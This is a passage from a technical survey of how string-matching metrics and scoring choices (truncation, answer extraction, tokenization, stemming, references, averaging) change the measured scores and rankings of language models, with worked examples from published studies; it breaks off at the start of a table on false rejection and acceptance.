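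In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from the metric. They observed that a model's average error in predicting the next token (a word, part of a word or group of digits) falls smoothly as the model grows, so the probability p of getting one token right rises smoothly. Exact match on an answer of L tokens is about p^L, which stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply. Token edit distance, which counts wrong, missing and extra tokens, is about L × (1 − p), so it improves as steadily as p does.

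If every answer in the addition task had three digits and each digit were right independently, exact-match scores of 1%, 8% and 80% would correspond to digit accuracies of about 22%, 43% and 93%. Exact match rose by about 6 points per doubling of model size between the first two models and by about 19 points per doubling between the last two, so progress seems to have sped up suddenly. Digit accuracy would have risen by about 19 points per doubling and then by about 13, which shows no acceleration. Three models are too few to establish the shape of either curve.

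Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea by having four models from the GPT-3 family multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. For answers of four or five digits, exact-match accuracy jumped sharply, while token edit distance on the same outputs improved gradually. They also generated more test questions and found that the small models' exact-match accuracy was low but above chance. A model that is right once in 1,000 tries would usually score zero on a test of 100 questions.

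They then examined published claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tasks, and found that over 92% used one of two all-or-nothing metrics: exact match, or a multiple-choice grade that gives 1 if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option and 0 otherwise.

Critics have objected to the choice of edit distance. Berti and colleagues point out that if a model answers 2724 for 4237 + 5487, token edit distance may count one small error, although the correct answer is 9724 and the model is off by 7,000. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that on a word-unscrambling task, token edit distance barely distinguished easy questions from hard ones and was only weakly related to exact match. These are good reasons not to use edit distance to measure arithmetic or unscrambling, but they don't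 refute the calculation showing that exact match can jump when token accuracy doesn't.

Another objection is that some jumps remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval, during training. Performance improved abruptly once the training loss fell below a certain level, whether measured by accuracy, the probability of the right option or the Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities). *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures, including the average length of the words the models produce. Neither result depends on a string metric, so all-or-nothing string matching can't explain them.

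Two other studies in the survey suggest that the choice of models also matters. Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained 200 to 250 small models at each size, varying only their random starting points. Near the size where an ability appeared, the models split into two distinct groups, one that had learned the task and one that hadn't. The share that succeeded rose smoothly with size, but a researcher who trained only one model per size could see a sudden jump. Sun and Wang (2025) analysed thousands of models from a public leaderboard and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks.

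A sudden rise in exact match is weak evidence of a new ability, especially when the answers are long, but not every such rise is an artefact of strict scoring. An easy check is to compute a per-token score on the same outputs. If that score also jumps, strict scoring doesn't fully explain the rise.

### High floors, narrow ranges and ties

A lenient metric can fail in the opposite way, by giving every output nearly the same score. Take the reference "The committee approved the budget for the school on Monday" and the output "The driver parked the van near the station on Friday". The sentences are unrelated, but both contain "the" three times and "on" once, in the same order, so ROUGE-1 F1 and ROUGE-L F1 are both 0.4. Edit similarity can also score unrelated strings above zero. The lines of code "return total" and "import numpy" match at two of their twelve character positions, so their similarity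 is 0.17.

Scores on long answers also rarely get near the top of the scale, because two good summaries of the same document use different words. Differences between methods are therefore squeezed into a narrow range, where small effects of style or length can outweigh large differences in content.

Yen, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *HELMET*, a benchmark for models that read long documents, scored the same summaries with ROUGE-L and with GPT-4o as a judge. The judge checked which claims in the reference summary the output supported, and which of the output's sentences the reference supported. These are the results for some of the models when the input was up to about 128,000 tokens long:

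| Model | Legal cases, ROUGE-L | Legal cases, judge | Novels, ROUGE-L | Novels, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 25.1 | 58.3 | 17.0 | 34.5 |
| GPT-4o | 23.8 | 53.5 | 17.0 | 32.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.8 | 44.0 | 14.5 | 29.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.6 | 43.9 | 17.7 | 19.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22.0 | 15.1 | 16.4 | 3.1 |

On both tasks, ROUGE-L ranks the tiny Llama 3.2 1B above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On novels, GPT-4o beats the Llama model by only 0.6 points on ROUGE-L but by almost 30 points on the judge's score. ROUGE-L also barely reflects the benefit of reading more of the book. As GPT-4o's input grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, its ROUGE-L score rose from 15.9 to 17.0, while its judge score rose from 13.6 to 32.9.

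The judge's scores span a wider range partly because a rule gives any incoherent or repetitive summary a 0, which lowers the weakest models' scores. The judge, GPT-4o, also scored its own summaries, though it ranked Gemini's higher. Even allowing for both points, it is implausible that a model with 1 billion parameters summarises novels better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The ranking of stronger models can also depend on the metric. *MedConclusion* (2026) asks models to write the conclusion of a biomedical abstract from the rest of it. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L scores, but GPT-5.4 came first on all five of the judge's criteria. The judge's scores for the strong models were close together, so the disagreement is about small differences. In *AcademicEval* (2025), which has models write the titles, abstracts and introductions of papers, the judge's preferences only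 partly matched the pattern in the ROUGE-L scores.

All-or-nothing scores have a different problem, which is that they produce many ties. On a hard task, nearly every answer gets 0, however close it is. In one task from Bai, Lv and colleagues' *LongBench* (2023), another long-document benchmark, a model must count the distinct passages in a set that includes repeats. If the right number is 20, an answer of 19 gets the same 0 as an answer of 3. Eight models scored between 1.0 and 6.5 out of 100, with Vicuna-v1.5-7B-16k first and GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k second at 4.5. The task has 200 questions, so the gap between those two is four right answers, and a few lucky guesses could have decided their order.

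### Averages over unlike metrics

LongBench has 21 datasets in six categories and uses whichever metric is customary for each task. Bai and colleagues noticed that summarisation and code completion did little to distinguish strong models from weak ones, and suggested that ROUGE-L and edit similarity may not be sensitive enough. The artificial tasks, such as counting passages or finding the passage that a summary describes, behaved very differently. Models either did well or scored close to zero. These are the lowest and highest category averages among the eight models:

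| Category | Metric | Lowest | Highest | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on one document | token F1 | 21.4 | 45.1 | 23.7 |
| Questions on several documents | token F1, ROUGE-L | 16.2 | 36.2 | 20.0 |
| Summarisation | ROUGE-L | 15.2 | 24.8 | 9.6 |
| Learning from examples | accuracy, token F1, ROUGE-L | 41.3 | 57.6 | 16.3 |
| Artificial tasks | exact match | 3.3 | 51.0 | 47.7 |
| Code completion | edit similarity | 36.4 | 54.1 | 17.7 |

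The tasks account for some of this, since a model that can't find the right passage can't get a middling score. A plain average of the six categories gives the most influence to the one with the widest range of scores. GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k has the highest overall average, 44.7, and InternLM-7B-8k the lowest, 22.6. The artificial tasks account for 36% of that gap and summarisation for about 7%, although each category has a nominal weight of one sixth.

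A single category can decide a ranking. LongChat-v1.5-7B-32k averages 31.6 overall and Vicuna averages 30.5, and each leads in three categories. LongChat's 7.7-point lead on the artificial tasks adds 1.3 points to its average, which is more than the gap between the two models. Vicuna would lead by 35.6 to 35.3 without those tasks, or by a tenth of a point if only code completion were left out. If we rescale each category so that the worst of the eight models gets 0 and the best gets 1, LongChat leads again, by 0.51 to 0.50. Since the order changes with these choices, the averages give no good reason to prefer either model.

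Bai and colleagues warned that tasks that separate models more sharply could dominate such an average. They recommended looking at each category separately, though they also reported an overall figure. Researchers still average over the tasks, particularly in work on cache compression. A language model stores the results of earlier computations in a cache as it generates text. The cache becomes very large for long documents, so compression methods discard part of it. *Predicting Future Utility* (2026) compares these methods by their mean score over 16 LongBench datasets. Two of them have means of 42.36 and 43.98. On TREC, where the model sorts questions into types and each answer is right or wrong, they score 48.0 and 56.5. On QMSum, a meeting-summary task scored with ROUGE-L, they score 23.10 and 23.09. TREC accounts for a third of the difference between the two means, and QMSum for none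 of it.

Small samples make this worse. *Small Frequency Corrections Can Change What Survives KV Cache Compression* (2026) also weights the 16 tasks equally, with only 12 or 13 examples from each. One more right answer on an all-or-nothing task raises the overall average by about half a point. A single summary's ROUGE-L score would have to rise from 0 to 100 to have the same effect. A half-point difference between two compression methods could therefore come from a single answer, so it makes sense to run a significance test before ranking them.

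How researchers combine scores from documents of different lengths also affects the order. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *100-LongBench*, argue that an average score mixes a model's general ability with its ability to cope with long inputs. Their alternative, LongScore, is the percentage change from the model's average on short inputs of 2,000 to 6,000 tokens:

LongScore = (score on long inputs − score on short inputs) / score on short inputs

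Of four models, Qwen2.5-14B had the highest average score on long inputs, 40.7, but ranked last by LongScore, which is based on the percentage of its short-input score that a model loses on long inputs. Qwen scored 59.1 on short inputs, so it lost 31%. Llama 3.1 8B lost 17% and moved from third place to first. Llama 3.2 1B ranked second by LongScore, although its average on long inputs was only 20.4, half of Qwen's. LongScore is useful for comparing techniques that extend how much a model can read, but Qwen is still the best choice of these four for someone who needs correct answers about long documents.

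Yang and colleagues calculated LongScore from accuracy and judge-model scores. Using ROUGE-L instead would distort the percentages, because even unrelated text scores well above zero. If unrelated text scores 15 and a model drops from 25 on short inputs to 20 on long ones, LongScore shows a 20% loss, but the model has lost half of its margin over unrelated text.

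## Preparing outputs and references before scoring

An evaluation program has to produce two strings before a string metric can compare them. This involves choosing where the model's reply stops, which part of the reply is the answer, what counts as a word, and which references to use. Any of these choices can change a score by more than the difference between the methods being compared.

### Where the output stops

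Most programs limit a reply to a maximum number of tokens. They may also set a stop sequence, a string that ends the reply as soon as the model generates it. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, changed only the token limit for one model, Qwen3-8B, on the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

| Token limit | Replies cut off | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 0.08% |
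| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

Raising the output limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens changed seven final answers and corrected none of them. The average reply stayed at about 290 tokens, so the higher limit barely increased token use. A limit that is too low most affects models that write long replies. When Verma switched on the same model's reasoning mode and set the limit to 256, the model used every token for reasoning, and accuracy was 8.4%.

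Stop sequences can fail in the same way. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby et al., 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks. One ended each reply at the first line break. Qwen3.6 produced a line break while it was still reasoning, so its outputs were empty. Letting the model finish and then removing the reasoning raised its score by 85.9 points. Another benchmark allowed only five tokens, but the service that ran GPT-5.4 rejected any limit below 16. The scoring program graded the error messages as answers, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% because a few of the messages happened to contain the right letter. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.

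Cutting can also raise a score, as when a limit on the number of lines inflated one code model's edit similarity.

### Extracting the answer

If a model explains its reasoning before it answers, a program has to find the answer in the reply. Verma applied three extraction rules to the same set of GSM8K replies. Taking the last number gave an accuracy of 90.37%. Taking the number after four hash signs, the marker used in GSM8K's own solutions, gave 87.87%. A looser rule, which looked for phrases such as "answer is" or a closing equation, gave 54.59% because it often picked up a number from the middle of the working. The last-number rule did best in this test, but it would fail on a reply that ends "12 apples, which is 3 more than before".

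Large score differences between extraction or matching rules are unusual. The choice of rule affected eight of the ten models that Berriche and colleagues tested, but the median difference was only 1.3 points. The exception was Primus-Merged, which scored 0.3% on exact match and 80.0% when the output only had to begin with the reference. An average over many models would hide such a case, so it helps to read a few raw replies from every model before trusting its score.

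A low score can mean that the program failed to find the answer, or that it found the answer and then failed to match it with the reference. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, separated the two for 36 models on 15 tasks. They told each model to end with "Final answer:" and its answer, extracted the answer with a text pattern, and compared the resulting accuracy with the verdicts of a judge model. Human annotators agreed with that judge on 97.5% of the answers they checked. Some of the results were:

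| Model | Task | Change in accuracy | Due to extraction | Due to matching | Average change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | mathematics | −30.4 | −29.0 | −1.4 | down 13.3 |
| Qwen-3 32B | multiple choice | −23.8 | −0.5 | −23.3 | down 17.6 |
| Gemma-3 27B | questions on a passage | −28.7 | 0.0 | −28.7 | down 2.1 |
| Gemma-3 27B | multiple choice | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.2 | up 4.7 |

A better extraction rule would help Llama but barely help Qwen. The rule changes a ranking when it affects some models more than others. Gemma lost nearly 29 points on passages but fell only two places, because the other models also lost a lot. On multiple choice, its accuracy hardly changed, but it rose almost five places as others fell.

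*EuroLLM-22B* (2026), a report on a European language model, gives a small example of pattern matching reversing the order of two models. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, human graders put Qwen-3-32B ahead of Gemma-3-27B by 85% to 80%, while pattern matching put Gemma ahead by 80% to 79%. In other cases, even severe extraction failures leave rankings nearly unchanged. In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), the original extraction rule found no answer in 97.99% of one model's Korean replies. The researchers improved the rule until it failed on fewer than 15% of any model's replies, and the new rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.99 with the old ones.

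A program also needs a rule for replies in which it finds no answer. On one task in the cybersecurity audit, the released code left such replies out of the total. It found answers in only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 replies, and both were right, so Gemma-4 scored 100%. Counting the other 998 as wrong gives 0.2%.

Researchers disagree about whether a badly formatted answer should count as wrong. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* counts it as wrong because following instructions is part of the ability being tested. Berriche and colleagues checked all eight of their benchmarks, found that none was meant to test formatting, and so used a model to extract and judge the answers. Either policy is defensible if the paper states it, but a score that mixes knowledge with formatting is poor evidence about knowledge alone. Including a few solved examples in the prompt often gets the model to answer in the expected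 format, which avoids the problem.

### Case, punctuation and articles

The SQuAD clean-up lower-cases both strings and deletes punctuation and articles. This removes many harmless differences, but it can also erase errors. Deleting punctuation turns both "1.5%" and "15%" into "15", so an answer that is wrong by a factor of ten gets an exact match of 1. It also makes "-5" equal to "5". Deleting articles turns "hepatitis A" into "hepatitis", so an answer that leaves out the type also gets an exact match of 1. A dataset with many numerical answers needs a clean-up that removes the commas in "1,000" but keeps signs and decimal points.

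For longer texts, the same choices shift every score. Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021), in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, took the outputs of two translation systems, processed outputs and references in several common ways, and scored them again:

| Processing | BLEU, Japanese to English | BLEU, Chinese to English | chrF, Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5 | 36.6 | 0.653 |
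| Lower-cased | 26.9 | 38.2 | 0.664 |
| Punctuation standardised | 25.5 | 37.8 | 0.657 |
| Punctuation standardised, words split aggressively | 27.8 | 39.5 | 0.659 |

The Japanese-to-English system ranked second in its contest by BLEU, 1.1 points behind the leader's 26.6, although human judges ranked it first. If its developers had lower-cased the text and compared the resulting 26.9 with the leader's published score, their system would have appeared to lead on BLEU as well. chrF changed much less, partly because it compares characters and depends little on word boundaries.

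### Splitting text into words

Word-based metrics require a tokenizer, a program that splits text into words or smaller pieces. Tokenizers differ even on English text. For example, some keep "company's" as one word, while others split it in two.

The problem is much worse for Chinese, Japanese and Thai, which normally have no spaces between words. A program that splits only at spaces treats a whole sentence as one word. If the reference is 北京 ("Beijing") and the output is 在北京 ("in Beijing"), splitting at spaces gives two different words and a token F1 of 0. A Chinese word splitter separates 在 from 北京 and gives 0.667, and splitting into single characters gives 0.8. *M2QA* (2024), a question-answering dataset in several languages, therefore adds a Chinese word splitter to the SQuAD metric, which changed the scores substantially.

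Some scoring software fails without warning. According to *Comparing Approaches to Automatic Summarization in Less-Resourced Languages* (2025), the ROUGE package in Hugging Face's evaluation library can return scores at or near zero for languages in non-Latin scripts unless the user supplies a tokenizer. A researcher who saw only the scores could wrongly conclude that the model can't write the language.

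The choice of tokenizer can also distort a comparison between papers. *mLongT5* (2023) reports ROUGE scores for a new multilingual model alongside another paper's scores for an older model, mT5. It used the new model's tokenizer to score Chinese, Japanese and Thai, and a method similar to the older paper's for other languages. On ROUGE-2, the smallest new model trailed mT5 in Arabic, 11.01 to 14.79, but led in Japanese, 27.12 to 23.85, and in Thai, 21.39 to 17.28. The new model may be better at Japanese and Thai, but its lead could also come from the scoring, because a tokenizer that splits words creates token pairs within a single word, which are easy to match.

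No single way of splitting text into tokens suits every language. *Beyond N-Grams* (2025) compared tokenizers by how well the resulting scores agreed with human ratings of summaries. In languages such as Hebrew and Arabic, where word forms change a lot with grammar, a better tokenizer raised ROUGE-L's correlation with human ratings from −0.23 to 0.08, which is still close to zero. In languages such as Turkish, which build long words from many short parts, splitting at spaces worked better.

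### Stemming

Stemming cuts off word endings so that different forms of a word match. Take the reference "the committee approved new charters" and the output "committee approves new charter". Without stemming, they share two words, and ROUGE-1 F1 is 4/9, or 0.444. With the widely used Porter stemmer, they share four, and the score rises to 8/9, or 0.889. The stemmer can also match words with different meanings, since it reduces both "university" and "universe" to "univers".

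Some ROUGE packages apply stemming by default and others don't, so two researchers who both used the default settings may have computed different metrics.

### Software that disagrees about ROUGE and BLEU

Papers also often use the name ROUGE-L for two different versions of the metric. Lin defined one for single sentences and one for whole summaries. The summary version compares each reference sentence with every output sentence and pools the matches. If the reference is "The bank closed. The mayor resigned." and the output has the same two sentences in the opposite order, the single-sentence version gives 0.5 when each text is treated as one long string, while the summary version gives 1.0.

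Max Grusky's *Rogue Scores*, presented at the ACL conference in 2023, is a systematic review of more than 2,000 papers that used ROUGE. Only about one in five gave enough detail for someone else to reproduce the scores. Many didn't name their software, and 76% of the citations to ROUGE packages were to packages with scoring errors. Grusky also showed that, with a non-standard scoring set-up, a simple baseline that copies the first three sentences of a news article could score higher than the best published systems. Most errors are surely smaller, but readers can't tell which scores they affect when a paper doesn't name its software.

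BLEU had the same problem five years earlier. In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) scored one system's translations for twelve language pairs under several common set-ups. The scores for a pair differed by about 1 point on average and by up to 1.8, which is more than many papers claim as an improvement. Some systems then replaced rare words with a placeholder. It was easy to do the same to the references by mistake, which raised the English-to-Finnish score from 22.2 to 25.4. Post also tried to work out which set-up seven influential papers had used and found four unclear, including the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

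To fix this, Post wrote sacreBLEU, a program that takes unprocessed output, fetches the standard references and does its own tokenizing, so users never handle the references. It also prints a short line recording the settings. Researchers in sentence parsing had long avoided the problem in a similar way, by sharing one scoring program.

Researchers were slow to adopt sacreBLEU. Marie and colleagues examined 769 translation papers from 2010 to 2020 and found that in the last two of those years, nearly 40% copied scores from earlier papers for comparison, often without sacreBLEU. *TensorBLEU* (2025) later described sacreBLEU as the "gold standard" for published scores. Reporting in text generation more broadly has lagged behind. Among the 2023 conference papers that Schmidtová and colleagues surveyed, 63.6% of those using BLEU and 62.6% of those using ROUGE gave no implementation details.

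### Choosing and combining references

When a question has several references, a program can keep the highest score or take the mean. If an output scores 0.8 against one reference and 0.3 against another, the maximum is 0.8 and the mean is 0.55. The maximum makes sense when the references are different wordings of one fact, since an answer needs to match only one of them. For summaries, two good writers may choose different content, and an output can get a high maximum because it happens to resemble one writer's choice. The mean favours an output that covers what several writers thought important.

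Most summarisation datasets have only one reference per document, so the score depends on who wrote it. *References Matter* (2025) measured this on three datasets with several human summaries for each document. SummEval has 100 news articles with 11 references each, GUMSum has 48 documents from 12 genres with five references each, and DUC2004 has 489 news articles, most with four references of up to 75 characters.

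The researchers first scored the human summaries against one another. On SummEval, the ROUGE-1 scores of the human summaries of one article spanned about 35 points on average, while the scores of 20 summarisation systems on one article spanned less than 20. Then they drew one reference per document at random, ranked the systems, and repeated this 100 times. These are the average Kendall correlations between two such rankings, where 1 means that changing the references never changed the order:

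| Metric | SummEval (20 systems) | GUMSum (4 systems) | DUC2004 (4 systems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.99 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| METEOR | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| BERTScore | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| BLEURT | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

METEOR measures word overlap, and also counts synonyms and words with the same stem as matches. BERTScore compares a language model's numerical representations of words, and BLEURT is a model trained on human ratings.

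A correlation of 0.63 means about 18% of system pairs swap places when the references change. For BLEU on SummEval the share is 31%, and for BLEURT it is 7%. On GUMSum, ROUGE-L sometimes ranked the four systems in exactly opposite orders. But four systems form only six pairs, so a few swaps are enough to reverse the ranking.

The ranking on DUC2004 may be steady because the summaries are very short, as *References Matter* suggests, but the wider score gaps and larger test set could also explain it more simply. With all references in use, the four systems' ROUGE-L scores ranged from 32.8 to 41.7 on DUC2004 but only from 34.2 to 35.3 on GUMSum. DUC2004 also has ten times as many documents, so random differences between references have more chance to average out. A ROUGE ranking can therefore stay the same when the references change if the gaps are wide and the test set is large, but it probably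 won't if systems are within a point or so of each other on a few dozen documents.

Extra references make a metric's rankings steadier, especially when its score is the mean across references. On SummEval, ROUGE with the maximum score needed five to ten references to become as steady as BERTScore was with one, while ROUGE-L with the mean overtook BERTScore once both had more than three. A steady metric can still be inaccurate, since one that only counted the words in the output would give the same ranking whatever the references. With only one reference, BLEURT, the steadiest metric on SummEval, agreed less well than ROUGE with human ratings of individual summaries.

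### What a paper must state

For someone else to reproduce a score, a paper has to give:

- the token limit, any stop sequences, and the share of replies that were cut off
- the extraction rule, preferably as code, and how replies with no answer were counted
- the clean-up applied to outputs and references, including how it handles numbers
- the tokenizer, and whether stemming was on
- the exact variant of the metric, such as ROUGE-L F1 for whole summaries, with the software and its version
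- the number of references per question and how their scores were combined
- the version of the test set

The last item matters because datasets change. Post points out that a popular English-to-German test set has two versions, with 2,737 and 3,004 sentences, and that many papers don't say which they used. Berriche and colleagues looked for 72 settings across their eight benchmarks and could not recover 44 of them from the documentation alone.

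Publishing the raw outputs is better still, because anyone can then apply a different extraction rule or metric without running the model again. It also exposes faults that a list of settings would not. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), which describes a shared format for storing results answer by answer, compared official records from the HELM benchmark suite with re-runs. On one reasoning task, the official replies from the Pythia model were blank and had scored zero, while the re-run produced real answers, some of them correct.

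## Scoring short factual answers

A question such as "Who painted *Nighthawks*?" has a short answer, so a string metric has few words to compare. A wrong word that may do little harm in a 100-word summary usually makes a two-word answer false, even though half of the answer's words still match.

The references are also incomplete. Kamalloo and colleagues cite a question about Beijing's former name, for which the reference is "Peking". "Jicheng", a much older name, is also right, but it shares no words with the reference. Other references are wrong or damaged. In *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) found a single opening bracket as the reference for a question about the season in which a television character dies.

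Chat models make matching even harder because they answer in sentences. Wang and colleagues found that a system trained on a dataset's own short answers gave answers averaging 4.8 tokens, while the averages for four language models ranged from 31 to 50 tokens.

### Exact match against human judgment

In 2023, Kamalloo and colleagues drew 301 questions at random from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, and collected answers from 12 models. Ten looked up passages in Wikipedia and were trained on similar questions to give answers of a few words. The other two were versions of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and answered without looking anything up. The zero-shot version was given only the question, and the few-shot version was also given 64 other questions with their answers.

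Two of the authors judged the 1,490 distinct answers without knowing which model had produced each one. They could use a search engine. They disagreed on 13.6% of the answers, and a third annotator settled those. These are the results for seven of the models, with ranks among all 12:

| Model | Exact match (rank) | Token F1 | Human judgment (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMDR² | 53.2 (1) | 62.6 | 73.1 (joint 2) |
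| R2-D2 | 52.8 (2) | 61.4 | 71.4 (joint 4) |
| EviGen | 51.8 (3) | 59.5 | 67.1 (8) |
| FiD-KD | 50.8 (joint 4) | 61.2 | 73.1 (joint 2) |
| DPR | 45.9 (10) | 52.3 | 58.8 (12) |
| InstructGPT, few-shot | 33.9 (11) | 50.5 | 75.8 (1) |
| InstructGPT, zero-shot | 12.6 (12) | 27.5 | 71.4 (joint 4) |

The Kendall correlation with the human ranking is only 0.23 for exact match and 0.37 for F1. Most of the disagreement comes from the two InstructGPT rows. Among the other ten models, which all give short answers, the correlation for exact match is 0.64.

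The two InstructGPT rows also show that much of an apparent improvement can come from the form of the answers. Adding 64 examples to the prompt raised exact match by 21.3 points but human-judged accuracy by only 4.4, because the examples mostly taught the model to answer briefly.

The few-shot version's first place is less certain than its rise from eleventh, because it leads the next two models by only eight questions. All 12 models are long out of date, so their scores are only of historical interest.

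### Why exact match rejects right answers

The annotators accepted 493 answers that exact match had rejected. Kamalloo and colleagues sorted them by cause:

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning, different wording | 50.3% | "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" and "B. R. Ambedkar" |
| Question with many possible answers | 20.6% | "United States Postal Service" as an example of a government monopoly, missing from the references |
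| Different level of detail | 15.0% | "1960" and "July 4, 1960" |
| Ambiguous question or wrong reference | 14% | "Mestizos" as the largest ethnic group in Mexico, where the reference is "K'iche" |

The reported failures also include numerical equivalents, such as "about 3.99 degrees" and "3.97 degrees". Only 10.1% of the failures were answers that placed the reference inside an explanatory sentence, so checking whether the answer contains the reference would have fixed few of them.

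The proportions depend on which models are answering. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) examined four instruction-following models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama-2. Of 448 correct answers with an F1 of 0.3 or less, 61% were more elaborate than the reference. Another 11% answered open-ended questions, such as what the Watergate scandal was, in words the reference didn't contain. Ignoring extra words fixes the low scores of the more elaborate answers, but not of those that use different words.

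A regular expression, a pattern that describes a set of acceptable strings, can handle many differences in wording. For example, "(12 March|March 12),? 1998" accepts the day and month in either order, with or without a comma. Kamalloo and colleagues tested seven models on 444 questions from NIST's old question-answering contests, whose reference answers are patterns of this kind. The patterns ranked the models in the same order as human judges did, except for the two versions of InstructGPT, but they understated accuracy by 9.9 points on average because nobody can foresee every acceptable wording.

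### Containment on longer answers

Wang and colleagues tested containment on a larger scale. Their dataset, EVOUNA, holds human verdicts on five systems' answers to 3,020 questions from Natural Questions and 1,938 from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions. They scored the four language models by containment and the fifth system, DPR + FiD, by exact match with a reference answer. DPR + FiD finds passages and then writes a short answer from them.

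| System | Natural Questions, string match (rank) | Natural Questions, human (rank) | TriviaQA, string match (rank) | TriviaQA, human (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 65.4 (1) | 79.9 (1) | 81.6 (2) | 89.6 (2) |
| ChatGPT-4 | 61.8 (2) | 78.8 (2) | 82.1 (1) | 90.2 (1) |
| DPR + FiD | 59.2 (3) | 68.9 (4) | 73.5 (4) | 81.5 (4) |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 57.9 (4) | 73.0 (3) | 76.7 (3) | 84.5 (3) |
| GPT-3.5 | 50.7 (5) | 65.5 (5) | 71.0 (5) | 78.4 (5) |

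In these figures, the two rankings differ only on Natural Questions, where DPR + FiD and ChatGPT-3.5 change places, although Wang and colleagues write that the rankings diverge significantly. The paper also contains a second, conflicting set of human scores for Natural Questions, in which ChatGPT-3.5 comes last. The set in the table is more credible because it agrees with the paper's figures for how often string matching was right.

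String matching reversed the ranking of DPR + FiD and ChatGPT-3.5 because it rejected a larger share of the better system's right answers. It accepted 85.4% of the right answers from DPR + FiD but only 76.2% of those from ChatGPT-3.5. In a sample of string-matching errors on ChatGPT-4's answers, 60% were paraphrases. For DPR + FiD, the largest group, at 48%, was answers that gave only part of the reference, such as "Leonardo" for "Leonardo da Vinci". Even containment, which checks whether the reference appears in the answer, rejects these.

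### Answers that share no words with the reference

In *Semantic Answer Similarity for Evaluating Question Answering Models* (2021), Risch, Möller and colleagues collected 942 pairs of answers that different people had given to the same SQuAD questions. Annotators labelled each pair as different, similar or equivalent in meaning. In 566 pairs, the two answers had no words in common, but some of these were still equivalent, as "UV" and "ultraviolet" are.

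The paper proposes a metric called semantic answer similarity (SAS), which is a language model trained to rate how close two texts are in meaning. The model reads both answers together, so it can compare them directly. These are the Pearson correlations with the human labels:

| Method | No shared words | Some shared words |
|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| SAS | 0.56 | 0.75 |
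| Another human annotator | 0.61 | 0.68 |

F1 gives every pair in the first column the same score, so it can't distinguish the equivalent ones from the rest. It is much more informative when the answers share words. SAS did less well on pairs from Natural Questions, each made up of a reference and a real system's answer. Its correlation there was 0.31 for pairs with no shared words and 0.54 for the others. A trained similarity metric therefore only partly solves the problem of scoring answers that share no words with the reference.

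### Results with newer models

The same failures persist with later models. In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) re-scored eight open models' answers to about 4,200 questions from four reading-comprehension datasets. They compared the metrics with human labels on 1,288 answers. The average correlation was 0.22 for exact match and 0.40 for F1, compared with 0.85 for the best of three judge models.

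The figure for exact match is probably too low for the datasets as a whole. None of Llama 3.1 70B's answers in the labelled sample exactly matched the reference, although 61% did on one of the four full datasets. The labelled sample must contain unusually many answers that fail exact match.

The scores on the full datasets are better evidence of what can go wrong in a ranking. On DROP, where most of the answers are numbers, five of the models scored as follows:

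| Model | Exact match | Token F1 | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 45.6 | 56.0 | 75.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 34.2 | 50.8 | 83.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.0 | 45.1 | 58.8 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 18.1 | 27.1 | 48.5 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 13.9 | 25.6 | 78.3 |

Exact match scores the two Llama models almost the same, while the judge scores them 24.5 points apart. Both string metrics also rank Qwen 2 72B below a Qwen 2 model a tenth its size. The judge is a newer Qwen model, but a Llama judge also scores the larger Qwen far higher than the smaller one. Many of the mismatches are trivial. Ho and colleagues mention "93.5%" where the reference is "93.5", and "38 years" where the reference is a plain number.

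Exact match can still be useful for comparing conditions within one model. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) tests whether giving a model the first token of an answer helps it recall the rest. Across three datasets, the cue raised exact match by 9.5 to 25.6 points and F1 by 13.0 to 33.7, and both metrics rose for every model. Some of the gain may come from matching the reference's wording rather than from better recall, since the cue also fixes how the answer begins.

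### False rejection and false acceptance

A metric can reject a right answer or accept a wrong one. Suppose that the reference for the painter of *Nighthawks* is "Edward Hopper":

| Output | Correct? | Exact match | Containment | Word recall | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
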